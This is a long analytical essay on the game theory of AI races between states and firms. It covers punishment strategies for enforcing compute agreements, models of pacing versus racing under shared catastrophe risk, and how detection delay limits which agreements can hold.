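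The numbers come from a deliberately simple model, and its authors concede that such a sudden cut could be hard to carry out. The more serious limitation for AI is that their method covers only one stock, and they characterise only equilibria in which all the players are identical and follow the same rule. Rivals building compute each have their own stock, and they rarely start with equal amounts.

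## Punishment strategies that depend on past behaviour

With a history-dependent strategy, a country can base its response to an undeclared data centre on who built it and when. It can therefore punish a breach even after the illicit hardware has worn out.

Tolwinski, Haurie and Leitmann (1986), in *Cooperative equilibria in differential games*, worked out how such strategies can support an agreement in continuous time. Each player's "memory strategy" combines a cooperative path with a threat, which the player carries out as soon as the other leaves the path. Because the players can recall a departure, more outcomes can be equilibria than when they look only at current stocks. A related paper, *Definition and Properties of Cooperative Equilibria in a Two-Player Game*, builds the same kind of equilibrium for games played in stages, from one agreed sequence of moves and two announced retaliations.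 The 1986 paper is pure theory, without examples, so it leaves open whether a particular threat would deter a particular rival. That takes four premises:

1. The other side learns of the breach.
2. The punishment costs the cheater more than the breach gains it.
3. The injured side is willing to carry out the punishment when the time comes.
4. The cheater cares enough about the future for a later punishment to outweigh an immediate gain.

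Negotiators tend to spend most of their effort on detecting violations. Ikle (1960) warned against this in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, arguing that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, shows that both detection and punishment can fail. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. According to Robert Kaufman, whom the paper cites, the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Domestic politics also limited its response to those that officials knew about or suspected. Better inspection would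 have helped only with the violations that the United States missed.

### How late a punishment can come

In the two-country example, both countries have agreed to build nothing. B breaks the agreement and starts building at its best rate, v/c units a year, where v is the value of a new unit to its owner and c sets the cost of building. A learns of this L years later and then follows the grim trigger strategy, racing for ever.

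B's own building gains it v²/(2c) a year after costs, from the first day onwards. At a discount rate of r, this is worth v²/(2cr) in total. A's building costs B w × v/c a year, where w is the damage from one rival unit, but only from year L onwards. Discounted to the day of the breach, that loss is e^(−rL) × wv/(cr). The trigger deters B if

e^(−rL) × wv/(cr) ≥ v²/(2cr).

Dividing both sides by wv/(cr) leaves e^(−rL) ≥ v/(2w). In the example v = (a − h)/(r + d) and w = (a + h)/(r + d), so v/w is (a − h)/(a + h). Taking logarithms gives

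L ≤ (1/r) × ln[2(a + h)/(a − h)].

With a = 1, the longest detection lag that the agreement can survive is:

| Discount rate | No shared harm (h = 0) | Shared harm (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 6.9 years | 17.9 years |
| 50% a year | 1.4 years | 3.6 years |

Once A finds out that B has cheated, racing is A's best choice whatever B does, so A is willing to carry out its threat to race. Deterring cheating takes much faster inspection when a government is impatient. If its leaders expected the AI race to be over in two or three years, for example, a government might discount future payoffs at 50% a year.

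Shared harm makes the agreement easier to sustain because it lowers the value of B's own compute, which reduces B's temptation to cheat, and raises the damage that A's compute does to B. The cost of building and the rate of depreciation drop out of the formula. Depreciation drops out because it wears down B's illicit compute and A's retaliatory compute at the same rate.

A less ambitious agreement can survive a longer lag. If the two countries agree only to halve their building rate, a cheater gains a quarter as much per year and loses half as much from the return to full racing. The permissible lag then rises by ln(2)/r, which is 6.9 years at a discount rate of 10%.

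Downs and colleagues call this dimension the depth of cooperation, how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and apply a discount factor of 0.95. A two-period punishment is enough to enforce a 5% tariff cut, but even an endless one can't enforce a cut of more than 37.19%.

Downs and colleagues use the model to argue against what they call the managerial school, whose members include Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. Members of this school observe that states mostly comply with their treaties and that enforcement plays little part. They attribute most lapses to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and prefer consultation to punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high, but reply that states choose which treaties to sign and usually choose ones that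 require little of them. The SALT II arms treaty, for example, would have let the superpowers' nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%.

I think the reply is persuasive for compute. -->

 

An agreement to stop or sharply slow the build-up of compute would require states to give up something they badly want, so their good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that they would comply with it.

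### From short races to the harshest threat

A permanent race is often more punishment than the agreement needs. Suppose that after discovering the breach, both countries race for T years and then stop building again. With h = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%, B gains 1.39 a year while its cheating goes unanswered and loses a net 6.94 a year once both race. The punishment deters B if

e^(−rL) × (1 − e^(−rT)) × 6.94 ≥ (1 − e^(−rL)) × 1.39.

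The right-hand side is B's gain while A is unaware, and the left-hand side is its loss during the punishment. (Both sides leave out a common factor of 1/r.) If a year of cheating goes unseen, 1 − e^(−0.1T) has to be at least 0.021, so T is about 0.2 years, or 11 weeks. Without shared harm, the yearly gain and the net yearly loss are both 5.56, and the renewed race has to last about 1.1 years. The required length grows faster than the lag:

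| Cheating goes unseen for | Race needed, no shared harm | Race needed, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 0.2 years |
| 3 years | 4.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 years | 10.5 years | 1.4 years |

In the example, A deters B less by matching the breach than by racing, though many people would find matching fairer. To match, A builds one unit for every unit that B built. Each illicit unit is worth v to B, and A's matching unit, built L years later, reduces B's payoff by w. The first unit that B builds in any year costs it almost nothing, so B will cheat a little unless the discounted loss, e^(−rL) × w, is at least v. With h = 0.5, matching deters all cheating for lags of up to 11 years. Without shared harm, v equals w, so B gains from cheating if there is any delay. If A then takes a year to respond, B's best plan is to cheat by about 0.32 units a year, roughly a tenth of its full racing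 speed. Downs and colleagues likewise conclude from their tariff model that a punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it could gain from the violation, but need not equal either the breach or the damage to the victim.

Matching can also turn one breach into endless retaliation if both countries practise it and neither distinguishes a punishment from a new breach. A copies B's building, B copies A's the year after, and so on. The managerial school worries about such a "long echo of alternating retaliations", a phrase Chayes and Chayes took from Robert Axelrod. In the example, each country then builds in alternate years, which does about half as much harm as a full race.

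*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) studied how states might use such responses to slow an arms race or maintain a treaty. A state bargains tacitly when it tries to influence a rival through its actions rather than through diplomacy. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a Cold War article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2011, gives an example from the physicist Richard Garwin. He suggested that the United States temporarily disable half its nuclear forces, partly by piling 20 metres of earth over missile silos. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent.

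The article also simulates an arms race in which, as in the two-country example, each side's best increase is the same whatever the other does. One type of rival copies the first state's last change in arms, another keeps building regardless, and a third answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. The first state doesn't know which type it faces, and it may also misperceive what the rival has done. With a perception bias larger than the one in the simulation, tacit bargaining becomes almost impossible. This is a serious limitation for compute, because a rival can hide a data centre more easily than a change in its bomber fleet. The evidence for the theory is also thin. Koremenos (2011) credited Downs and Rocke with the insight that states do best when they leave some cooperation informal, but knew of no systematic test of it.

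The other extreme is the harshest punishment that a country could credibly threaten. Abreu (1988) proved in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that any outcome that some subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained with one punishment per player, used for every breach by that player. If the player resists its punishment, the others restart it.

Countries whose strategies depend on past behaviour can threaten each other with something worse than the race. Suppose that A detects breaches at once, and that after a breach both countries must build 5 units a year, three times their racing speed, for ten years before they return to restraint. With h = 0.5, each loses about 184, compared with 69 from racing for ever. Each would prefer to build only 1.67 units a year, but doing so would restart the ten years, and a country that did so for ever would lose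 236. Both therefore carry out the punishment. If there were no limit on how fast countries could build, they could always threaten something harsher.

Abreu's theorem is about repeated games, but it also applies to the two-country example, because existing stocks there do not affect what either country gains by building. The threat is alarming as a policy, since carrying it out would leave each country with more than 21 units of compute after ten years, whereas in the ordinary race neither would ever hold more than 8.3.

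### What patient players can sustain

*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) sets out to refine a version of the folk theorem, a general result about how much such threats can achieve. In that version, if players hardly discount the future, any feasible outcome can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that it gives each player at least what that player could secure against the worst the others might do. Both restraint and the race meet this condition in the prisoner's dilemma.

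*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extends the result to games in which players' actions change the state of the world, and so the choices they have later. Compute stocks are one such state. A cheater has more ways to profit from a breach in these games, but Dutta found that sufficiently patient players can still sustain the same range of outcomes as in a repeated game.

*Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* explains that Dutta's result requires the payoffs that very patient players can sustain to be independent of the state in which they start. To guarantee this, Dutta assumed that no single player can stop the state from moving on. Any advantage is then temporary, so a patient enough player will disregard it. Hardware fits this assumption fairly well because it depreciates, but a capability lead that let its holder keep everyone else behind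 permanently would violate it.

Extreme patience is also a doubtful assumption for governments that can change course within weeks but need years to build data centres. In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games with Infrequent State Changes*, Peski and Wiseman let players act more and more often while keeping the discount rate and the speed of state changes fixed. Some outcomes that would give every player at least its secure minimum may then be impossible to sustain. This model seems closer to a compute race, and it makes the specific lags and discount rates more informative than a theorem about unlimited patience.

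### Would the injured side really punish?

Punishing cheating by racing raises the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce, which could make the threat to race less credible. In the two-country example, the threat stays credible until h reaches a, and at that point neither country wants to cheat.

That reply assumes that the two governments agree about the harm. Suppose B sees no harm, while A puts h at 0.9. A's best punishment is then to build only 0.33 units a year, which lowers B's payoff by 1.1 a year, while cheating raises it by 5.6 a year. B would cheat even if A found out at once, so faster inspection cannot help. The same is true whenever A puts h above 0.5. A worried government is therefore a weak enforcer against a sceptical one, unless it can threaten something other than building more compute, such as sabotaging data centres, which Fudenberg and Koh mention among recent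 proposals.

A subtler problem is that A has a reason to forgive B. When A discovers the breach, each country would lose a further 69 from a permanent race, but neither would lose anything by signing the old agreement again. B will therefore propose signing it again. If B expects A to accept, it can cheat for a year, keep the 1.3 it gains, and cheat again later. Subgame perfection does not rule this out, because it only requires that no country can gain by changing its strategy alone. Here both countries change their strategies together, which economists call renegotiation.

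The countries can avoid the problem by choosing a punishment that A would not want to end early. For example, B could be required to build nothing while A builds 1.67 units a year, which would gain A 1.39 a year and lose B 8.33. After a year of undetected cheating, the punishment would need to last about nine weeks with h = 0.5, or a little over six months without shared harm. B would submit because resisting would bring another round, and it would be no more tempted to resist the first round than to break the agreement.

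This arrangement also rewards A for accusing B falsely, so both sides would need evidence that neither could fabricate, perhaps from a neutral inspectorate. Compensation might be better, because a payment hurts the cheater without adding to anyone's compute. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) showed that in stochastic games with voluntary payments, simple rules that impose a penalty and then return to cooperation can achieve anything that more elaborate rules based on public information can.

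The best argument against severe punishment is that inspectors can make honest mistakes. Suppose they wrongly report a breach once every 20 years on average. Under a grim trigger, the first error starts a race that never ends, and with h = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%, the expected loss to each country is about 23. If each report leads only to the 11-week race, the expected loss from all future errors is about 0.7. The two governments could also agree to ignore weak evidence, but this would make cheating easier to hide.

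Governments cannot forgive every reported violation that might be a mistake, or cheating would go unpunished. Edward Green and Robert Porter addressed this problem in a model of cartels whose members see market prices but not one another's output. When the price falls too low, the members punish one another for a limited time, even though bad luck may be to blame. *Cooperative Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Sequential Games* (1987) extends the method to a much larger class of dynamic games, including a fishery example. Chisik applies the method to tariffs and finds that economic shocks can set off periodic trade wars between countries that do not want to abandon their agreement. An agreement on compute with imperfect inspection would probably have occasional short races for the same reason, and governments would have to recognise them as part of the agreement rather than as its collapse.

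Finally, no punishment removes the compute B has already built. After a year of cheating, B has a lead of about 1.5 units. Iklé distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. A programme by A to match B's compute would be of the first kind. Deterrence in the example does not depend on such a programme, because v already includes all the value B will ever get from an illicit unit, and the punishment outweighs that value.

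A could also demand that B scrap the extra hardware, threatening to race if B refused, though B would keep any model it had already trained. The calculation also assumes that B's lead never weakens A's ability to respond. If a year's head start let B build faster from then on, or interfere with A's data centres, B would gain more and A could punish it less than the formula assumes, so the longest safe lag would be shorter than 6.9 years.

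## Pacing and racing under a shared risk of disaster

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 working paper, Fudenberg and Koh build their model around a disaster that ends the game for both sides, which the two-country example does not include. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

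Each firm chooses how fast to raise its capability, at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). It can change speed at any moment and sees its rival's capability without delay. Safety, meaning progress in alignment research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and so sets a moving threshold.

While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which may grow with the leader's distance above it. The trailing firm's capability has no effect on the hazard. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger, which lasts until safety catches up. (In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the risk disappears once every firm has stopped.)

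Until a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. Let α = 2 and β = 1. A firm that gains 0.1 units of capability then raises its own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by almost 10%. If both gain 0.1, both profits rise by about 10.5%. Development costs nothing, so the hazard is the only reason to go slowly.

Now let the discount rate r be 3 and g be 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary. If the firms discount the future at 50% a year, one unit is six years.

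Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold. If they pace, their capabilities rise at speed 0.5, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5, and they face no risk. As a multiple of a firm's initial profit rate, this is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400.

If they race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1, but a constant hazard λ acts like additional discounting, so racing is worth

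1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

Racing adds 0.5 to the growth rate compared with pacing but carries a penalty of λ, so the firms do better by pacing together if λ is above 0.5.

When the hazard is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. In one of their illustrations, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for every unit of distance above the threshold. Racing firms would face a hazard of 3.2 after one unit of time, but the effective hazard is 0.9 because the firms discount later danger heavily and a disaster may strike before they reach it. The effective hazard depends on both how impatient the firms are and how dangerous the technology is.

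### Three levels of risk

Two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace instead of racing. The upper one, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down alone. With the numbers above, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

The table shows one effective hazard from each range. The last column is for a leader on the threshold and 0.1 units ahead. It paces until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, so the leader goes back to racing.

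| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows, rival always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 |

At 0.3, permanent pacing fails. A firm that races from a tie sets the frontier itself, and its rival can at best keep level. The racing firm therefore earns at least 0.435 whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it accept the 0.400 from pacing. Both firms earn more when both race, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm would want a pacing agreement. The people who would want one are outsiders who would suffer in a disaster.

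At a hazard of 0.9, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the leader expects its rival to catch up and then pace alongside it, slowing down is worth 0.370 to it, compared with 0.345 for racing. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth only 0.340. This is again a stag hunt, but with a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 units ahead would race forever even against a rival willing to pace. That lead is about 21 months if a unit of time is six years.

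At 1.2, the leader gains by slowing even though its rival never will, because a short period without risk is worth more to it than the lead it loses. Racing from every position is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. However, if the firms are tied and only one slows down, the other becomes the leader and the hazard stays the same. Comparing these two strategies therefore does not rule out another equilibrium in which tied firms race.

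The prisoner's dilemma does not arise in any of the three ranges because the firms see each other's progress at once. A firm that speeds up from a tie cannot get ahead if its rival matches it immediately, so in effect it chooses a speed for both of them. The temptation to cheat returns in an extension of the model where each firm's newest work stays hidden for a while.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it narrows the gap in growth between pacing and racing. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium if g is at least 0.1, and racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium if g exceeds 0.55. If the hazard starts at zero and rises gently with distance, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close g is to 1.

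Patience matters less than in the repeated game. With a constant hazard, r does not appear in either cutoff, because cheating brings no quick gain that later punishment would have to outweigh. If the hazard rises during a race, more patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages, which favours pacing.

A firm stuck in the racing equilibrium might try to get out by publicly committing to go slowly. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research in which competitors should also slow down if the commitment is credible. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds only a limited response. In his model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. When one lab cuts its share from 50% to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. This lowers the chance of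 catastrophe from 75% to 57%, whereas binding all three labs to the same cut would lower it to 6%.

In Gan's model, when the race is nearly level, labs respond to a rival's slight restraint by slowing down if the prize for winning is large compared with what each lab would be worth anyway, and by speeding up if the prize is small. Each lab chooses one share at the start and keeps it, so none can promise to slow down only for as long as the others do. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on that conditional promise.

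### Why a shared disaster does not always deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the severity of a potential disaster makes no difference to a race already under way. In his model, the first player to deploy artificial general intelligence wins almost everything if the system is safe, and both players suffer equally if it isn't.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and it has a 50% chance of being safe. If each player would lose 20 in a disaster, the player that deploys first expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 − 1 = −6, and the other expects −10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If each would lose 200 instead, the expected payoffs are −96 and −100. Being first is still better by 4, because the disaster lowers both payoffs equally. Tan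 uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss, and a more severe disaster makes this region larger.

The trailing firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model is in a similar position. It races because the hazard depends only on the leader, so holding back would not reduce it. The leader, though, can lower the hazard for a time by slowing down, and two tied firms can avoid it altogether if each matches the other's speed. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so he compares deploying first with deploying second and omits the case in which both wait.

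His argument is sound if the other side is certain to deploy, but an agreement would try to remove that certainty. His result therefore describes the race that follows when an agreement fails, and does not show that an agreement must fail. It also helps explain why warnings about catastrophe may not slow anyone down unless they change what each side expects the other to do.

### What memory adds

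The pacing equilibrium described so far uses Markov strategies, which depend only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead chooses its best reply, which may be to pace or pause immediately, to race a little further first, or to race forever. Tied firms race if they are below the threshold and pace along it once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, and if they are too far above it, they race forever.

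This strategy already includes a credible punishment, because if one firm runs ahead, its rival races to catch up. The rival is willing to do this even when the risk of disaster is high, since catching up doesn't increase that risk.

It also tolerates small errors. With a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms will wait for safety to catch up if they are no more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. If a unit of time is six years, two firms racing from the threshold would reach that point in about nine months. Beyond it, waiting would expose them to the hazard for so long that they do better by continuing to race.

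With history-dependent strategies, the firms could instead use a grim trigger, which punishes any deviation from pacing with a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that this sustains permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The same condition applies to Markov strategies, so history-dependent strategies do not sustain permanent pacing at lower levels of risk than Markov strategies do.

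This is because no firm can exceed speed 1. In the compute example, countries could deter cheating by threatening to build at three times their racing speed, but here the worst a rival can do is race. A firm that cheats at a tie can therefore always secure at least the value of racing.

The grim trigger also requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, because otherwise the threat to race might not be credible. If the hazard is 0.9, falling one unit behind where racing would have taken it would divide a firm's profit by e², or about 7.4, but multiply its chance of surviving by at most e^1.8, or about 6. The firm would therefore rather race. If the hazard were high enough, the firm would prefer to hold back, and its rival would know that. The Markov strategy has no such limit and punishes cheating less destructively, so it looks like the better basis for an agreement. After a small error,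 it returns the firms to safety, while the grim trigger sends them into a permanent race.

The grim trigger result covers many kinds of profit function, but it requires pacing to be worth at least as much as racing for each firm at every later level of capability. If the firms foresee that racing will become the better choice at some point, for example because profits will by then rise steeply with capability, they cannot sustain permanent pacing.

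Memory does allow other outcomes, some of which pay more than pacing. The two firms' combined profit can be higher when only one advances. They earn 5.4 together (2.7 each) if both have a capability of 1, but 7.8 together if one has 1 and the other has 0, with almost all of it going to the leader. They might therefore take turns racing and pausing, so that only one advances at a time, and threaten to race permanently if either breaks the pattern. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such an equilibrium exists if the hazard is constant, lies between the two cutoffs, and satisfies r + λ < α.

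The running example does not meet the last condition, but r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6 do. With these values, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm, while the turn-taking equilibrium in the proof is worth more than 5. Turn-taking is dangerous, however, because the hazard runs continuously except at the moments when the firms draw level. One firm is always racing, so the leader's capability is always at least half the time elapsed, and with g = 0.5 it never falls below the threshold.

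The first turn lasts 4 units of time, after which the chance that no disaster has happened is 9%. The second turn lasts about 60, and the firm whose turn it is collects nearly all of its expected profit towards the end, when the chance of having avoided disaster is below one in a trillion. The payoff is high only because profits grow exponentially without limit, so they become large enough to outweigh the tiny chance of surviving to collect them. An equilibrium that pays the firms more than pacing can therefore be far more dangerous.

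At low risk, memory may add nothing. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λeff is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold is a permanent race. Each firm can guarantee itself the value of racing, and when the firms are this impatient, no other path gives them as much in total, so any alternative would leave at least one firm worse off than if it raced. With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 5, so r = 5 and a hazard of 0.3 are enough. With r = 3 and the same hazard, the condition fails. Permanent pacing is still impossible, but the theorem does not exclude equilibria in which one firm runs ahead.

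Fudenberg and Koh also look for an upper limit on the risk of disaster in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A firm can pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to survive. The rival can keep both firms safe for a while, and it won't accept an equilibrium that gives it less than it would get by doing so. This guarantees the pausing firm some minimum payoff. If each firm can count on that minimum later, it can guarantee itself more now, and repeating the argument raises the minimum further. An equilibrium with too much risk would give the firms less than this minimum, so it cannot exist.

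The method requires r > α and g > 0.5, and it limits risk only where pausing guarantees a firm more than racing does. If g is 0.6, the hazard is 0.9 and the other numbers match the running example, pausing does not guarantee more, so the calculated limit is as high as the risk of racing throughout.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The firms count a disaster only as lost profit. A government, or an executive who feared dying in the disaster, would count more than that. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.400. If a disaster also imposed an extra loss on each firm equal to two-thirds of what its business would be worth under pacing, racing and pacing would be worth the same, and any larger loss would make pacing worth more. The lower cutoff may therefore be much too high for states, if their leaders believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might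 apply to the United States and China, and note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took account of the losses to society.

The model probably also understates the case for pacing because it treats development as free. If racing used up 8% more of each firm's profit than pacing, the two would again be worth the same at a hazard of 0.3. Frontier developers spend heavily on chips and electricity, so the true difference could well be larger. But once a firm has paid for a data centre, leaving it idle saves little, so pacing looks less attractive than before construction began.

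Other assumptions make pacing look easier than it is. One is that anyone on or below the threshold faces no risk. If pacing still carried a hazard of 0.2, the hazard from racing would have to exceed 0.7, instead of 0.5, before the firms preferred to pace. The firms are also assumed to know exactly where the threshold is and how fast it moves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a regulator who does not know how productive safety research will be. The regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for ending the delay only if it can rule out very low productivity. If two rivals disagreed about the threshold, one firm's careful pacing could also look like a breach to the other.

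The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also cannot affect safety themselves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so going faster leaves less for safety. If racing slowed safety progress in the same way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, g would fall, both cutoffs would rise, and racing would make pacing harder to restore.

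More safety work does not necessarily slow a race. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety effort from 5% to 25% of its compute leads racing labs to increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs made the same safety effort under a common limit on research.

These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The common limit maximizes the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

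The effect of having more than two developers is less clear. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. In Gan's model, labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research when there are two labs, 50% with three, and the maximum of 95% with four. This assumes that extra labs add no danger of their own. If each lab does add danger, the labs may do less capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

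*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds the opposite. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, so the disagreement comes from differences between the models rather than between schools of thought.

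A third firm poses a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's strategies because a leader that slows down lowers the hazard only until a rival passes it, which is likely to happen sooner when more rivals are close behind.

The fixed speed limit is the hardest assumption to reconcile with competition over compute. It lets each firm match the other at once, so neither can gain by cheating when they are tied. A real developer's top speed depends on the compute it has already built, so a firm with twice as much as its rival can break away from a tie and the rival cannot keep up.

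Developers don't choose how much compute to build in either Fudenberg and Koh's model or Gan's. In Gan's model, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute grows at a fixed rate, so a lab that holds back has more of it when it reaches each later stage. If the lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, it takes 22 months instead of 18 to get through the period he studies. By the same logic, a firm could accumulate unused compute while respecting a limit on capability, then use it to advance quickly. Monitoring under an agreement to pace therefore has to cover the stock of compute as well as the models trained on it.

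## Detection delay and the shrinking time to respond

Monitoring takes time, and a cheater keeps advancing until the other side notices. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this makes a safety agreement between great powers close to hopeless. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he reasoned that a government convinced enough of AI's power to worry about its dangers would also see that being a few months behind could leave it behind for good. In a tight race, he wrote, "breakout", where one side secretly advances while the other still complies, would be too easy, and any arms control would be "extremely unstable".

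The objection assumes that a lead in AI could be decisive. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage of the US-led coalition over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks even a few months could be decisive if AI research sped up enough. Each side would be tempted to seize such an advantage and would fear that the other was about to. He would rather see the United States and its allies build a comfortable lead, use part of it to work on safety, and use their power to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He thinks the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons came about this way.

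Cheating is always possible, so an agreement depends on the complying side detecting it while a response can still restore that side's position. The time it has to do this is called the response window. Two models from autumn 2026 make it possible to calculate how much detection delay an agreement can survive.

### Progress that stays hidden for a while

An extension of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model adds a fixed lag L before firms see each other's progress. A firm's new work stays inside the firm during the lag, and it earns profit and adds to the risk of disaster only once it becomes public.

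A firm that starts racing can therefore pull ahead during the detection lag L, while its rival still paces. The rival races too once it finds out, but both firms then move at top speed, so the rival never closes the gap that opened during the lag.

The running example from the previous section (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5) shows how much delay this allows. In that example, pacing forever is worth 0.400. Let the hazard above the safety threshold be a constant h.

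A cheater's profits go through two stages. While the rival is still pacing, they grow at rate α − βg = 1.5, and discounting and the hazard together take away 3 + h, so their present value shrinks at rate 1.5 + h. Once the rival races as well, profits grow at only α − β = 1 and their present value shrinks at rate 2 + h. Adding up both stages, cheating is worth

B(L) = [1 − e^(−(1.5 + h)L)]/(1.5 + h) + e^(−(1.5 + h)L)/(2 + h).

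The agreement survives as long as B(L) is no more than 0.4. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

e^(−(1.5 + h)L) = 0.8 × (1 − h) × (2 + h).

At a hazard of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.832. Its logarithm is −0.184, and dividing by −2.1 gives a longest lag of about 0.09. The same steps give the other rows of the table. In the last column, one unit of time is again six years.

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | In calendar time |
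|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 25 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 44 months |
| 1.0 or more | no limit | no limit |

At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth only slightly more than an open race from the start (0.400 against 0.385), so a small head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile. After a lag of 0.09, the cheater's permanent lead makes its profits about 4.5% higher than in a level race. At a hazard of 1.0, cheating would be worth no more than 1/2.5 = 0.4 even if the rival never found out, so fear of the disaster keeps each firm at a safe pace without any threat from the other.

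Impatience shortens the longest lag, although it had no effect on the two cutoffs when the firms could see everything. If r doubles to 6, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 falls from 0.61 to 0.29. The cheater benefits from its secret lead first and suffers from the open race later, so an impatient firm finds cheating more attractive.

A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing from the start remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high. If the rival will race anyway, a firm that slows down falls behind without lowering the hazard.

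So delay can destroy an agreement, as Aschenbrenner says, but the delay required ranges from none to years. In the model, hidden work neither speeds up research nor poses any danger until its release. A real lab could use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, so its lead might grow during the lag and the agreement could tolerate less delay. But if an unreleased system could cause a disaster, a cheater would put its current profits at risk from the first day, which would make cheating less attractive.

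The firms can also shorten the lag themselves. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the firms would gain by committing to show their internal progress before release, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Admitting such evaluators was the only step Amodei took alone in September.

Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that a lead is worth too little in this model. It raises the cheater's profits by some percentage and the contest continues, whereas he is worried about a lead that ends it.

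### How quickly a follower catches a paused leader

Gan studies that kind of breakout in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two-country model used in the opening section. Both countries have agreed to pause, and one of them, the follower, is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader has until the follower catches up to detect this and restart its own programme. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

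The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and slows to nothing as the follower catches up.

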